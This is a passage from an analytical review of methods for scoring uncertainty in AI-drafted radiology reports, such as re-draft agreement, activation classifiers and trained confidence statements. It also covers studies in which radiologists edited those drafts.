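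Wang and colleagues at Boston University tested the score by checking whether the most uncertain sentence in each report was also the least precise, meaning that the reference report confirmed the smallest share of its terms. This was true in 82.9% of reports by RaDialog and 81.2% of reports by a second model. The least uncertain sentence was the most precise in only 59.1% and 59.6% of reports, respectively.

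The paper does not report a chance rate to compare with the 82.9%. In a report of seven sentences with no ties, a random pick would be right 14% of the time. But ties are likely. A sentence with three terms can only have a precision of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the average RadGraph precision of RaDialog's reports was 0.215, which suggests that many sentences scored 0. If three of the seven sentences tied for the lowest precision and picking any of them counted as correct, the chance rate would be 43%, and if five tied, it would be 71%.

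Some of the hits may also be automatic, because the researchers gave the lowest possible precision and the highest possible uncertainty to any sentence in which RadGraph found no terms, such as "The patient is status post sternotomy". The test also picks exactly one sentence per report, however many are wrong, so nobody can convert the 82.9% into a flag recall.

Another of their experiments avoids most of these problems. When they deleted the 13% of sentences with the highest uncertainty, the reports' RadGraph precision rose from 0.215 to 0.229. Deleting the same share at random raised it to 0.217. The score does carry information about errors, but the gain is modest.

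### Word probabilities

Repeated drafting costs time, and the model already produces a number for every word it writes. The simplest score averages the surprise over the J words of a sentence:

u(s) = −(1/J) · Σ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gave to word j. A related measure, entropy, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Both have an obvious flaw. "Small left effusion" and "blunting of the left costophrenic angle" can describe the same finding, so the model may divide its probability between two phrasings while the finding itself is not in doubt.

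The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. The 54 reports that Zhang and colleagues flagged for having the highest average entropy averaged 3.2 wrong sentences each, compared with 2.5 for the rest, a much smaller gap than RadFlag found. Entropy did better in a test on single findings, with an AUROC of 0.736, possibly because averaging over a whole report dilutes the scores of the few words that matter.

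### Scores from the model's internal activations

That test comes from *ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2024). The method reads numbers that MedVersa computes internally while it writes. Every layer of the model produces a list of 4,096 numbers for each piece of text, and ReXTrust uses the list from layer 16.

The software splits the draft into single findings, so "No evidence of pneumonia, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" becomes three. For each finding, it compresses the lists to 1,024 numbers and passes them through an attention module, which combines information from all the words. It then averages the result and converts it to an estimated probability that the finding is wrong.

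Unlike RadFlag, ReXTrust has to be trained on examples of errors. Hardy and colleagues trained it on drafts for 1,923 X-ray examinations from 231 patients and tested it on 424 examinations from 58 other patients. A GPT-4 model labelled the errors using the same three grades of support as RadFlag.

| Score | AUROC on the same findings |
|---|---|
| ReXTrust | 0.875 |
| ReXTrust without the attention module | 0.868 |
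| RadFlag | 0.800 |
| Entropy | 0.736 |
| UniHD, which looks for visual evidence | 0.657 |
| EigenScore, which compares activations across re-drafts | 0.603 |

ReXTrust scored 0.896 on findings that would affect treatment. A weighted mix of ReXTrust and RadFlag scored 0.882 on all findings, so re-drafts add only a little information beyond the activations.

Part of that 0.875 may have little to do with the patient's image, because a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn that MedVersa is usually wrong about tubes and usually right when it rules something out. Negative findings are especially likely to be labelled as correct, since a report that doesn't mention a disease counts as confirming its absence. Hardy and colleagues compared ReXTrust with RadFlag within five topics, and ReXTrust did better in each, so topic alone can't explain its lead. But they didn't compare it with a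 classifier given only the words of the finding, which would show how much the activations add.

At first, it doesn't matter for flagging why a score is right, because a flag on a typical error is still correct. It matters once radiologists notice that every sentence about a tube is flagged, because they could have learned from a week of using the drafts that those sentences are often wrong.

### Confidence that the model writes itself

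A model can also write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of the report. Without special training, this works badly. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Google's MedGemma gave 6,081 of 6,131 sentences a score of 6 or higher, although only about 43% of the sentences were correct. The AUROC was 0.558.

The same paper presents ConRad, a method for training the model to give better numbers. The model writes reports with confidences, a language model checks every sentence against the reference report, and a reward tells the training program which confidences to make more likely. For a report of m sentences the reward is

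R = (λ/m) · Σ [fᵢ · log pᵢ + (1 − fᵢ) · log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, fᵢ is 1 if the sentence is right and 0 if it is wrong, and λ is a scaling factor. RadFlag uses λ for a threshold instead.

This is the logarithmic scoring rule, which rewards truthful confidence because the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence p equals q, the sentence's chance of being right. Without the scaling factor, the expected reward is q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p). Its slope is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q, zero when p equals q and negative when p is above q.

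With q = 0.7, for example, stating 0.7 earns −0.61 on average and stating 0.9 earns −0.76. Stating 1 would earn minus infinity, because the penalty for a wrong sentence grows without limit as the stated value approaches 1, so the program caps the stated values. A simpler reward of p for a right sentence and 1 − p for a wrong one would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence, because stating 0.7 would earn 0.58 on average and stating 1 would earn 0.70.

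The researchers trained the model on 1,500 X-ray examinations and let the reward change only the confidence numbers, not the report's wording. Sentence-level AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.633. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of sentences that are right, fell from 0.438 to 0.239.

Both results are weaker than they sound. Only about 42% of the sentences were right, so a program that printed "4" after every sentence would have had a calibration error of about 0.02. ConRad is still overconfident. It gave 73% of sentences a score of 6 or more, and fewer than half of those were right. Of the 53 sentences that scored 10, about a third were wrong. The scoring rule can make a model's scores accurately reflect the information its internal state holds about a sentence, but it can't add to that information.

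If the published averages weight every sentence equally, they also allow an estimate of how many wrong sentences flags would catch. Flagging every sentence with a ConRad confidence below 6 gives a recall of about 33% at a precision of 72%. This is no better than RadFlag's recall of 28% at a precision of 73%, because ConRad flags 27% of all sentences, in drafts where 58% are wrong. Flagging as many sentences at random would give a recall of 27% at a precision of 58%. ConRad also flags about 18% of correct sentences, three times RadFlag's rate on MedVersa.

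In the break-even condition, the benefit of flags comes from recall and the extra look that a flag prompts. If radiologists looked equally hard at randomly placed flags, those flags would deliver about four-fifths of ConRad's benefit. Researchers who only compare flags with no flags could therefore attribute to the score a gain that comes mostly from making radiologists look twice. A third group with randomly placed flags would separate the two effects.

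Asking for confidence may also make the drafts slightly worse. MedGemma's reports without confidences scored 0.283 on GREEN, a measure that compares findings and errors with the reference report. They scored 0.268 when the prompt asked for a confidence per sentence, and 0.262 after ConRad's training.

ConRad did better when it gave one confidence score for the whole report. Training cut the calibration error from 0.642 to 0.106 and raised the correlation with the report's GREEN score from 0.14 to 0.43. Other types of score tested in the paper had correlations close to one another: 0.37 for a small classifier on the model's activations, 0.34 for word probabilities and 0.33 for agreement between re-drafts. On 50 reports rated by clinicians, ConRad's report-level confidence separated acceptable reports from the rest with an AUROC of 0.61, up from 0.49 before training.

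The scores also stayed well calibrated on IU X-Ray, an Indiana University collection not used in training, where calibration error fell from 0.310 to 0.034.

### Redrafting instead of flagging

A low score can also send the draft back to the model rather than on to a radiologist. *CogRad* does this with a small component that computes a confidence between 0 and 1 from the average of a sentence's word representations and the average of the image representations. Before each rewrite, the system raises its suspicion scores for all image regions by half, up to a maximum of 1. It rewrites a report at most twice.

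The design gives some reason to doubt that the component can spot wrong sentences. Training pushes the grounding score of every word in the radiologists' reports towards 0.9, but the published formula has no term that pushes the score of false text down. The image average also covers the whole X-ray, which the model divides into 49 or 144 patches, and a small pneumothorax at the top of one lung would change only a few of them.

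The paper's ablation, in which the researchers retrained the system with parts removed, doesn't show whether low-scoring sentences are wrong more often or whether redrafting corrects them. They removed the checking component's training loss but kept the redrafting loop, and they measured the reports' wording rather than their accuracy. Without that loss, CIDEr, a measure of word overlap with the reference report, fell from 0.322 to 0.273 on the large CheXpert Plus collection and from 0.724 to 0.605 on IU X-Ray. Removing a second loss as well raised the IU X-Ray score to 0.655, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that both losses help.

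The full system's reports still contained many errors. In both collections, about 44% of the diseases and devices they mentioned were absent from the reference reports.

If redrafting works, it also removes the sentences that would have been flagged for the radiologist, and most of the remaining errors are in sentences with low uncertainty scores. A hospital that used the same score for redrafting and flagging would see few flags and have little reason to trust the unflagged sentences. It would be better to flag the final draft using a second, independent score.

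### Access, cost and data

The scores a hospital could use depend largely on how much access the vendor gives to the drafting model. Measuring agreement between re-drafts requires only the model's text, so an outside company could add this score to a commercial product. Scores from activations and confidence trained into the model require access to the model itself.

| Source | Access needed | Extra work per draft | Labelled data for the score | Sentence-level test |
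|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | Model weights | Ten drafts instead of one | None | Example report |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Temperature setting | Ten re-drafts, about seven GPT-4 queries | 300 reports, for the threshold | MedVersa: recall 28%, precision 73% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Text output | Ten re-drafts, term extraction | None | RaDialog: least precise sentence found in 82.9% of reports |
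| Hardy and colleagues, 2024 | Internal activations | One pass of a small classifier | 1,923 examinations | MedVersa: AUROC 0.875, single findings |
| *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, 2026 | Ability to retrain the model | One number per sentence | 1,500 examinations | MedGemma: AUROC 0.633, whole sentences |
| *CogRad*, 2026 | Ability to train the whole system | Sentence scoring, up to two rewrites | The system's own training reports | Word overlap of reports only |

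The time that re-drafts add depends mostly on how the software compares them. Using timings from 2024, the Boston University group estimated that comparing five sampled reports pairwise with GPT-4 would take about 11 minutes per X-ray. RadFlag needs fewer queries because each query compares one sentence with all ten re-drafts. Either method can run while the examination waits in the queue, so the delay matters mainly for urgent images.

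The results in the last column can't be ranked against each other, because the drafting models, units of text and labelling rules all differ. The gap between 0.875 and 0.633 therefore doesn't measure how much better activations work than stated confidence. The MedGemma result is for whole sentences, which can mix right and wrong claims. ReXTrust avoids this by splitting the text into individual findings.

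Scoring methods can be compared fairly only within a single test, and two tests offer useful comparisons. On MedVersa's findings, activations did better than re-drafts, which did better than word probabilities. On whole reports by MedGemma, trained confidence came first and activations second, but their margins of error overlapped. In both tests, the researchers had developed the top-ranked method themselves.

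The drafts in these tests were also much worse than the best ones. Between 37% and 58% of sentences were wrong in the tests of RadFlag and ConRad, compared with 2.6% in the drafts that Sharma and colleagues evaluated. Topic explains much of how the scores rank MedVersa's sentences, because the model is so often wrong about devices. If a drafting model had no such weak spot, topic would be less useful for separating wrong sentences from correct ones, and the scores' recall on the few remaining errors could be quite different.

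## The errors that sentence scores miss, and the disagreement over what counts as an error

### Confident errors

Confident errors occur whether the score comes from re-drafts, internal activations or stated confidence. They are easiest to count in the sentences that MedGemma scored after its ConRad training. The table gives estimates based on the averages in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*.

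| Stated confidence | Sentences | Share that are wrong | Share of all wrong sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1,683 | 72% | 33% |
| 6–7 | 2,528 | 60% | 42% |
| 8–9 | 2,053 | 44% | 25% |
| 10 | 53 | 36% | 0.5% |

Flagging every sentence with a confidence below 8 would cover two-thirds of the text and still miss a quarter of the wrong sentences. After training, the model gave full confidence to fewer than 1% of sentences. Before training, it gave full confidence to 1,379 sentences, but the reference reports supported only 45% of them, barely more than the 43% supported among all its sentences.

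Wang and colleagues at Boston University also concluded that their score misses confident errors, because the least uncertain sentence was the most precise one in only 59.1% of reports. The other 40.9% is not a rate of confident errors, though, since a sentence can be mostly right and still rank below one that is entirely right. Their result for pneumothorax is more worrying. The correlation between report-level uncertainty and quality was −0.53 across all of RaDialog's reports (−1 would be a perfect relationship) but only −0.08 in the pneumothorax group, where the score was almost no help in identifying bad reports. The researchers suspect that the model was trained on too few examples, since pneumothorax made up only about 1% of positive cases in its training data.

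Other scores also perform poorly on the same finding. Hardy and colleagues tested ReXTrust on the findings with its most confident scores, those in the top or bottom quarter of their category. It correctly classified 91% of findings that mentioned pneumonia and 84% that mentioned pleural effusion, but only 62% that mentioned pneumothorax and 58% that mentioned tubes. (The paper reports these as micro-averaged F1 scores, which equal accuracy when there are two possible labels.) RadFlag's low recall on pleural sentences is consistent with these results.

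Such software can give a falsely reassuring sentence a low risk score. In one of Hardy and colleagues' examples, MedVersa wrote that there was no definite focal consolidation. The radiologist's report did not support this, yet ReXTrust estimated the risk of an error at 8%.

### Why a model can repeat the same mistake

Ten re-drafts come from one model using the same numerical description of the image, so they differ only in the random choice of words. If the image component misses a thin rim of air at the top of the lung, the language component can draw only on the usual wording of reports, which is "no pneumothorax".

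Suppose the model has a 2% chance of mentioning the pneumothorax in each re-draft. The chance that all ten re-drafts leave it out is then 82% (0.98^10). RadFlag would flag the false "no pneumothorax" only if at least five of the ten reported one, which would almost never happen.

Invented findings can recur just as consistently across re-drafts. If each re-draft has a 70% chance of repeating a false finding, RadFlag's threshold for MedVersa catches the error about one time in seven. If the chance is 90%, it catches the error about one time in 600.

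*RadMatch*, a September 2026 paper on automated report evaluation, reports that Merlin, a model that drafts abdominal CT reports, described a prior hysterectomy in 84% of examinations. The figure was 86% among examinations whose reference report described a prostate. This seems to be an extreme case of a model taking a claim from its training reports instead of the scan, so re-drafts would probably repeat it.

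Drafts can also be consistent and wrong. A program that ignored the image and always printed the same normal report would never get a flag from re-drafts. *RadMatch* tested such a template on MIMIC-CXR and counted 2.53 clinically significant errors per report. Only three of ten chest X-ray models did reliably better, and the best of them had 2.08.

A score trained on labelled errors can still catch a mistake that appears in every re-draft, if the mistake is common enough in its training examples. ReXTrust assigned a 96% risk of error to a false statement about a breathing tube's position.

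### Findings that no sentence mentions

Omissions get no score, but the re-drafts contain some information about them. If seven of ten re-drafts mention a nodule that the candidate report leaves out, the software could show the radiologist a sentence that mentions it. RadFlag and the Boston University method don't use this information because they only check the candidate's sentences against the re-drafts. Checking the re-drafts' sentences against the candidate as well might recover findings that the model includes in some drafts, but not those it always leaves out.

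Using the score to delete text makes omissions worse. When ConRad kept only the sentences with full confidence, the GREEN score fell from 0.262 to 0.097 because this also removed most of the correct content. ConRad recommends flagging doubtful sentences for review instead of removing them.

Omissions are a large share of the errors made by openly available models. The best chest X-ray models in *RadMatch* conveyed about half of the significant findings in MIMIC-CXR's reference reports and either omitted or seriously misdescribed the rest.

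### The radiologist's report as an answer key

All of these figures depend on someone deciding which sentences are wrong. The usual reference is one radiologist's routine report, which omits some findings. If the radiologist overlooked a fracture, a correct AI sentence about it counts as wrong, and a flag on that sentence counts as a success. Diseases the report doesn't mention are treated as absent, so some AI sentences that wrongly rule out a disease count as correct.

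The reference reports also contain plain mistakes. Reviewers in the study by Sharma and colleagues found at least one error in 15.4% of the original reports.

A language model then compares the draft with this imperfect key. In the test of RadFlag, GPT-4 and clinicians disagreed on 16% of sampled labels. If those disagreements were random mistakes by GPT-4, equally likely on right and wrong sentences, they would have lowered the measured recall to 28% from a true value of about 39%.

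But the mistakes may not be random. GPT-4 produced both the scores and the labels in that test, so a phrase it tends to misread could get both a flag and a "wrong" label, which would make the score look better than it is. Using a different model for each job would reduce that risk.

Labeling errors matter more as drafts improve. In the drafts of Sharma and colleagues, 2.6% of sentences are wrong. In every 100 sentences from such drafts, a judge with 84% accuracy would label as wrong about 16 sentences that are right and about two that are wrong. Only 12% of the sentences labeled wrong would be wrong, and any flag recall computed from them would be close to meaningless. Tests on good drafts therefore need human labels or a much better judge.

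Some judges are much less reliable than others. *RadMatch* compared several judges' error counts with radiologists' counts of significant errors on 624 AI-written texts, using a rank correlation where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. GREEN scored 0.18 and RadMatch 0.52, but the comparison comes from RadMatch's developers and concerns whole reports. ConRad used a version of GREEN both to train its confidence scores and to test them, so its AUROC of 0.633 partly measures how well MedGemma learned to predict GREEN's output. GREEN's task in ConRad was to judge whether the reference supports a given sentence, which is simpler than counting errors, and it may be more reliable at that.

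### Radiologists who mark different sentences

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, three radiologists reviewed each report. They made 369 distinct corrections to the AI reports, counting both changed sentences and added findings, but only 74 (20%) came from more than one reviewer. For reports written by radiologists, it was 44 of 302 (15%).

Even this overstates the agreement, because two reviewers who changed the same sentence counted as agreeing, whatever changes they made. One AI draft placed the tip of a catheter in the upper superior vena cava. The first reviewer put it in the right brachiocephalic vein, the second described it as looping into the right jugular vein, and the third left the sentence unchanged.

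The 20% could mean that nearly all the corrections fix real errors and that reviewers overlook many errors. Each reviewer would then have caught, on average, only 40% to 47% of the errors that the three found together, depending on how many of the 74 shared corrections came from all three. That is lower than the 60% assumed for c0 in the break-even calculation, so flags could help more. Many of the corrections could also reflect taste, in which case the drafts have fewer errors than the count suggests, and flagging the sentences changed for taste gains nothing.

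A second review suggests that both are partly true. The three most senior radiologists re-examined every case in which someone had reported a critical error and decided by majority. The share of reports free of critical errors rose from 95.3% to 96.9% for AI and from 97.0% to 98.8% for radiologists. The critical-error rate therefore fell by about a third for AI reports and by more than half for radiologists' reports. The gap between the two rates stayed at just under two percentage points, but the AI rate went from about 1.6 times the radiologists' rate to about 2.6 times.

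Flag recall can vary widely with the rule for counting errors. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 369 corrections concerned wrong sentences, and that a score flagged 50 of the 74 shared ones and 50 of the other 295. Its recall would be 68% if two reviewers must correct a sentence for it to count as an error, and 27% if one is enough. A published recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without the counting rule.

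In the same data, if one reviewer's corrections were treated as flags and another's as the true errors, recall would be between 17% and 43%. RadFlag's recall of 28% and ConRad's of 33% fall in that range, but RadFlag flagged 14% of all sentences and ConRad 27%, while Sharma and colleagues' reviewers changed fewer than 3%.

### Which errors matter

Radiologists agree more on whether an error exists than on whether it matters. For *RadMatch*, a language model wrote three versions of each of 100 CT reports and inserted up to seven errors per version. Two radiologists compared each version with the original, without knowing where the errors were. The rank correlation between their error counts was 0.69 for all errors and 0.40 for significant ones. They recorded only three errors in 32 readings of the 16 versions that had no inserted errors.

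The radiologists judged only 29% of the errors significant, partly because an added finding is often benign. If that share held for AI drafts, flags with a recall of 28% could have caught nearly all of the significant errors or none of them. The share might not hold, because these were CT reports with deliberately inserted errors, and the radiologists compared texts without looking at the scans.

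Automated judges have the same weakness. Three radiologists checked RadMatch's decisions on 60 real pairs of reports and confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. They agreed with its rating for 75 of the 100 errors it had classed as significant. They saw its decisions before making their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. In ReXTrust's test, GPT-4o instead underrated some findings. A clinician reviewed 30 findings that it had rated as insignificant or unclassifiable and moved 8 of them to a category that needs treatment or follow-up.

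### Weighting the score by severity

One answer is to flag sentences by expected harm, the chance of an error multiplied by the severity of its consequences. In the invented draft about the woman with the catheter, the sentence about her heart had an uncertainty score of 0.55, and the false "no pneumothorax" had a score of 0.02. If missing a pneumothorax counts as 30 times as harmful as misjudging the heart's size, the pneumothorax sentence ranks higher, with 0.60 against 0.55.

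Software can estimate severity from the text. Hardy and colleagues had GPT-4o sort findings into four tiers. It graded a negative finding by the harm that could result if the finding were false, so "no pneumothorax" counted as an emergency. RadMatch also uses the reason for the scan, so "no pulmonary embolism" is critical if the physician ordered the scan to look for one and routine if nobody suspected it.

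This helps with confident errors, but only by flagging a whole topic. A weight of 30 would flag "no pneumothorax" in nearly every draft, whatever the image shows. MedVersa's pleural sentences were wrong 18% of the time, so flagging all of them would find every pleural error with a precision of 18%. A hospital could get the same result with a fixed checklist that includes looking for a pneumothorax after every catheter placement.

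ReXTrust was slightly better at ranking the findings that GPT-4o rated as clinically significant, but neither paper tested severity-weighted flags with radiologists.

### A second model that searches the image

Software has to analyze the X-ray itself to find omissions. *Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) describes RADAR, a system that does this after the radiologist has finished. An object detector draws boxes around regions that look abnormal, without naming the abnormality. RADAR compares these with the boxes the radiologist drew and suggests a second look at any region that the radiologist's boxes don't overlap.

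The researchers had no collection of real misses, so they simulated them by deleting one abnormality's box from about 30% of the abnormal images in a set of annotated X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam. RADAR found 204 of the 263 deleted abnormalities, a recall of 78%. Its precision was 44%, so about 260 of its suggestions were false. Adding a filter that skipped normal-looking X-rays raised precision to 48% but cut recall to 69%.

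Recall would probably be lower on real omissions, because the deletions were random, whereas radiologists and drafting models tend to miss faint findings, which are also harder for a detector to find. The detector alone found only 39% of annotated abnormalities in its validation test, and the paper doesn't explain why RADAR did twice as well. Merging the duplicate boxes that different radiologists had drawn may account for some of the difference.

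The overlap rule also causes RADAR to miss some errors. If the radiologist has boxed an effusion and a missed nodule lies partly inside that box, RADAR does not flag the nodule.

RADAR checks the boxes a radiologist has drawn on an image. To adapt it to AI drafts, a developer would have to link each sentence to a place on the image, which some drafting models, including MAIRA-2, already do. The detector should be independent of the drafting model, since two models trained on the same images may miss the same findings. Vutukuri and colleagues did not test RADAR with radiologists, so nobody knows how many of its correct suggestions radiologists would accept.

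### Proofreading the text

Other tools use only the report to check for contradictions, such as a left effusion in the findings that becomes a right one in the impression. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes one of the detectors mentioned earlier, a language model trained on reports with artificial errors. This training raised its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, from 0.538 to 0.780 on similar test reports.

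The researchers then ran it together with GPT-4 on 55,339 real chest X-ray reports, and both models reported the same type of error in 606. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these. Both confirmed the error in 99, and at least one did in 163, so precision was 50% or 82%, depending again on whether both radiologists or only one had to confirm an error. Nobody reviewed the reports that the models did not flag, so recall on real reports is unknown.

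One version of Kim and colleagues' software rechecks its own candidate errors and so raises fewer false alarms. It also lowered the cost per confirmed error from about $49 to $19, assuming each human review costs $3. On two collections of chest X-ray reports, precision (the share of flagged errors that were real) was 13.3% and 10.5%, with two real errors in each.

These proofreaders would find few errors in a fresh AI draft. The model generates each word based on the report so far, so its mistakes tend to be consistent with each other. In the invented draft, all the wrong sentences would pass, because the false consolidation and the false pneumonia support each other and "no pneumothorax" contradicts nothing else in the report.

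Proofreading software that checks only the text becomes more useful once the radiologist starts editing. If the radiologist deletes the consolidation from the findings but leaves "possible right lower lobe pneumonia" in the impression, the report no longer gives any basis for the diagnosis, and the software might detect the inconsistency.

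## Experiments in which clinicians edited AI drafts

The break-even condition depends on c0, the share of wrong sentences that radiologists catch in a draft without flags. The 60% in the worked example was an assumption. To measure c0, researchers have to know which sentences are wrong before anyone edits the draft, and the surest way to know is to plant the errors. They then check which of those errors remain in the edited text.

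Acosta, Dogra and colleagues planted errors in drafts of chest CT reports for *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024). The other four studies in the table used real AI output and mostly measured speed and overall quality. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists received complete drafts from a system called Janus-Pro-CXR. Pellegrini and colleagues offered radiologists the next few words as they typed. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* (2026), Hong, Lee and colleagues supplied a list of lesions instead of prose. The fifth study, from Mass General Brigham in Boston, appeared in the journal *Radiology* in 2025, and HospiMedica's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* summarises it.

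| Study | Readers | Cases | Who judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acosta and colleagues | 3 | 20 chest CTs | One independent radiologist; blinding not stated |
| Janus-Pro-CXR trial | 20 | 296 patients with chest X-rays | Five radiologists, blinded to which reports the model wrote |
| Pellegrini and colleagues | 3 | 50 chest X-rays | Software that compared the reports with the originals |
| Hong, Lee and colleagues | 2 | 30 brain MRIs | Comparison with lesions marked beforehand by three other physicians |
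| *Radiology* study, in HospiMedica | 5 | 758 chest X-rays | Two thoracic radiologists |

### Errors planted in CT drafts

Acosta and colleagues took 20 scans from a public collection and split them into two matched groups of ten. One board-certified radiologist and two residents each reported all 20 scans, ten starting from a draft and ten from a standard template that describes every organ as normal. Each reader saw each scan only once, so comparing the draft with the template on the same scan means comparing different readers.

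GPT-4 wrote the drafts without seeing the scans. It inserted the original report's findings into the normal template and, in half of the cases, introduced one to three errors, such as an invented or missing finding. The other drafts were therefore as accurate as the original reports.

The judging radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report when reports started from a draft (8 errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 when they started from the template (11 in 29, with one report lost to a recording fault). The difference was not statistically significant. A rough calculation, which assumes the errors were independent, suggests the data are compatible with anything from about 70% fewer errors with drafts to 75% more. Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts speed up reporting while maintaining accuracy, but a study of this size could not have detected a moderate loss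 of accuracy.

A second judge might also have counted differently. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, radiologists who scored the same reports agreed only moderately, with a Kendall's W of 0.44, where 1 is full agreement.

The pilot comes close to measuring c0, but the paper doesn't report how many of the eight remaining errors were planted. If the faulty drafts were spread evenly, about 15 of the 30 reports started from one, with 15 to 45 planted errors in total. If all eight remaining errors were planted, the readers removed 7 of 15 (47%) assuming one error per faulty draft, or 37 of 45 (82%) assuming three. The true share is higher if some of the eight were the readers' own mistakes, and lower if minor planted errors survived, since the judge counted only clinically significant errors.

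Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. GPT-4 selected the planted errors without access to the images, so they aren't concentrated on the faint findings that both drafting models and radiologists tend to miss.

### Highlights on abnormal text

In the pilot, the software highlighted whatever GPT-4 had inserted into the normal template, so every abnormal finding stood out whether or not it was right. These highlights were not uncertainty flags, because they did not depend on how likely a sentence was to be wrong.

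In the invented draft about the woman with the catheter, the highlights would probably cover every sentence except the most dangerous error, "There is no pneumothorax". Among the planted errors, the highlights would cover every invented finding but no missed ones, because the template's normal wording would appear in their place. In the half of the drafts without planted errors, all the highlighted text was correct.

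This kind of highlighting could still change how carefully radiologists read. It may help them delete invented findings while drawing their attention away from false statements that an organ is normal. To find out, researchers would have to count the remaining errors of each type and include a group that gets the same drafts without highlights. The pilot did neither, so its results combine the effects of the draft and the highlighting.

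### How many AI errors survive editing

The brain MRI study gives better evidence on the AI's own errors. Hong, Lee and colleagues had two neuroradiologists report 30 scans with the AI's list of lesion positions and sizes, and again without it at least three weeks later. The paper gives only percentages, but they fit a total of 44 real lesions, so the counts can be calculated.

| | Real lesions reported, of 44 | False lesions reported |
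|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 43 | 9 |
| Reader A without AI | 43 | 5 |
| Reader A with AI | 43 | 1 |
| Reader B without AI | 44 | 9 |
| Reader B with AI | 44 | 4 |

Reader A's AI-assisted reports contained one false lesion, so this reader rejected at least eight of the AI's nine false lesions. Reader B rejected at least five, and also reported the one lesion the AI's list had omitted.

Both readers reported fewer false lesions with the AI than without it, although the AI itself marked nine false lesions. This is possibly because they dropped doubtful findings that the AI had not marked. Doing so would have helped here, but it would do harm when the AI misses a real lesion, just as trusting an unflagged sentence would do harm when the sentence is wrong.

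The study is small, and its design allows other explanations for the results. The AI session always came first. The researchers chose the scans to include three kinds of tumour, so the readers were not searching mostly normal images as they would in routine work. Several authors are affiliated with the software's developer.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes six physicians who edited AI drafts of discharge notes. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented statement, that staff had applied a splint and a dressing. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. With only six decisions about a single error, the true share of physicians who would leave it in could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

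The audit also found six omissions. When the same physicians wrote notes for those cases by hand, 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item, so the authors concluded that the missing details were of low importance. An experiment therefore needs notes written without AI for comparison, because a detail missing from an edited draft can be attributed to the AI draft only if the clinician would otherwise have included it.

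Speech recognition has a longer history than AI drafting. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to notice, because the clinician has to recognise what is missing.

Editing is probably less effective in radiology than these results suggest. Clinicians checking a transcript may remember what they said, and a doctor can check an invented splint against the patient's record. But a radiologist has to interpret the image to check a drafted sentence, and another radiologist may interpret it differently.

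The radiologists in *RadMatch* didn't log every planted error, even though they had the original report beside the altered one. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. If each entry matched one planted error, they found between 60% and 84% of the errors in the last group. They may have recorded some errors together or thought some changes too trivial to log. But an editor with only the image and the draft would probably find fewer.

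These results are consistent with an assumed c0 of 60%, but also with much higher or lower values. None of these studies reports how many wrong sentences from a real radiology draft remained in the final report.

### Junior radiologists with drafts

The Janus-Pro-CXR trial had a stronger design for measuring quality. At three Chinese hospitals, the researchers randomly assigned 20 residents with one to three years of experience to work with or without AI drafts. For each patient, one resident from each group independently reported the X-ray.

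The five judges scored the reports from 1 to 5. Reports written with a draft averaged 4.36 for quality, and those written without one averaged 4.12. For agreement with the published report, the averages were 4.30 and 4.14. Scores also varied less with drafts (the standard deviation for quality was 0.50, compared with 0.80 without drafts), which suggests that the drafts mainly prevented poor reports rather than improving good ones.

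The judges' direct preferences fit that reading. They picked the better of two reports for each patient, and at least three of the five preferred the AI-assisted report in 54.3% of cases. With 296 patients, the margin of error runs from about 49% to 60%, so the result is hard to tell from an even split. The draft alone beat the unaided resident's report in only 30.4% of cases, so most drafts needed the resident's work to compete with it.

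The paper's confidence interval for the difference in quality, 0.22 to 0.28, looks too narrow for 296 patients whose scores varied this much. The width fits better if the analysis counted all five judges' scores as separate observations. The interval also doesn't account for each group having only ten residents. If the AI group happened to include two or three unusually good residents, their skill would appear in the results as an effect of the drafts.

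The judges also scored the residents' versions, before senior radiologists revised them, so the trial didn't compare final reports. The seniors' revisions may have removed most of the difference between the groups, or seniors may have accepted a fluent AI-assisted report more readily. The published reports weren't an independent reference standard either, because they came from seniors who had seen the residents' versions.

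Residents with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, and residents without drafts in 36.1% of the same patients, a difference of about 48 people. The researchers suggest that the drafts made residents more confident, and give the example of "possible bilateral bronchitis" becoming "bilateral bronchitis". But they didn't check the extra diagnoses against CT scans or the patients' later course, so the paper doesn't show whether those diagnoses were right. If the image was ambiguous, removing "possible" made the report less accurate.

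In the *Radiology* study, agreement and quality scores also rose with drafts, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, reports that radiologists with drafts caught more abnormalities of several kinds. For a widened mediastinal silhouette (a broad shadow in the middle of the chest), their sensitivity rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. Higher sensitivity helps patients only if it doesn't bring too many false alarms. The review also reports that the study's corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the model's developer.

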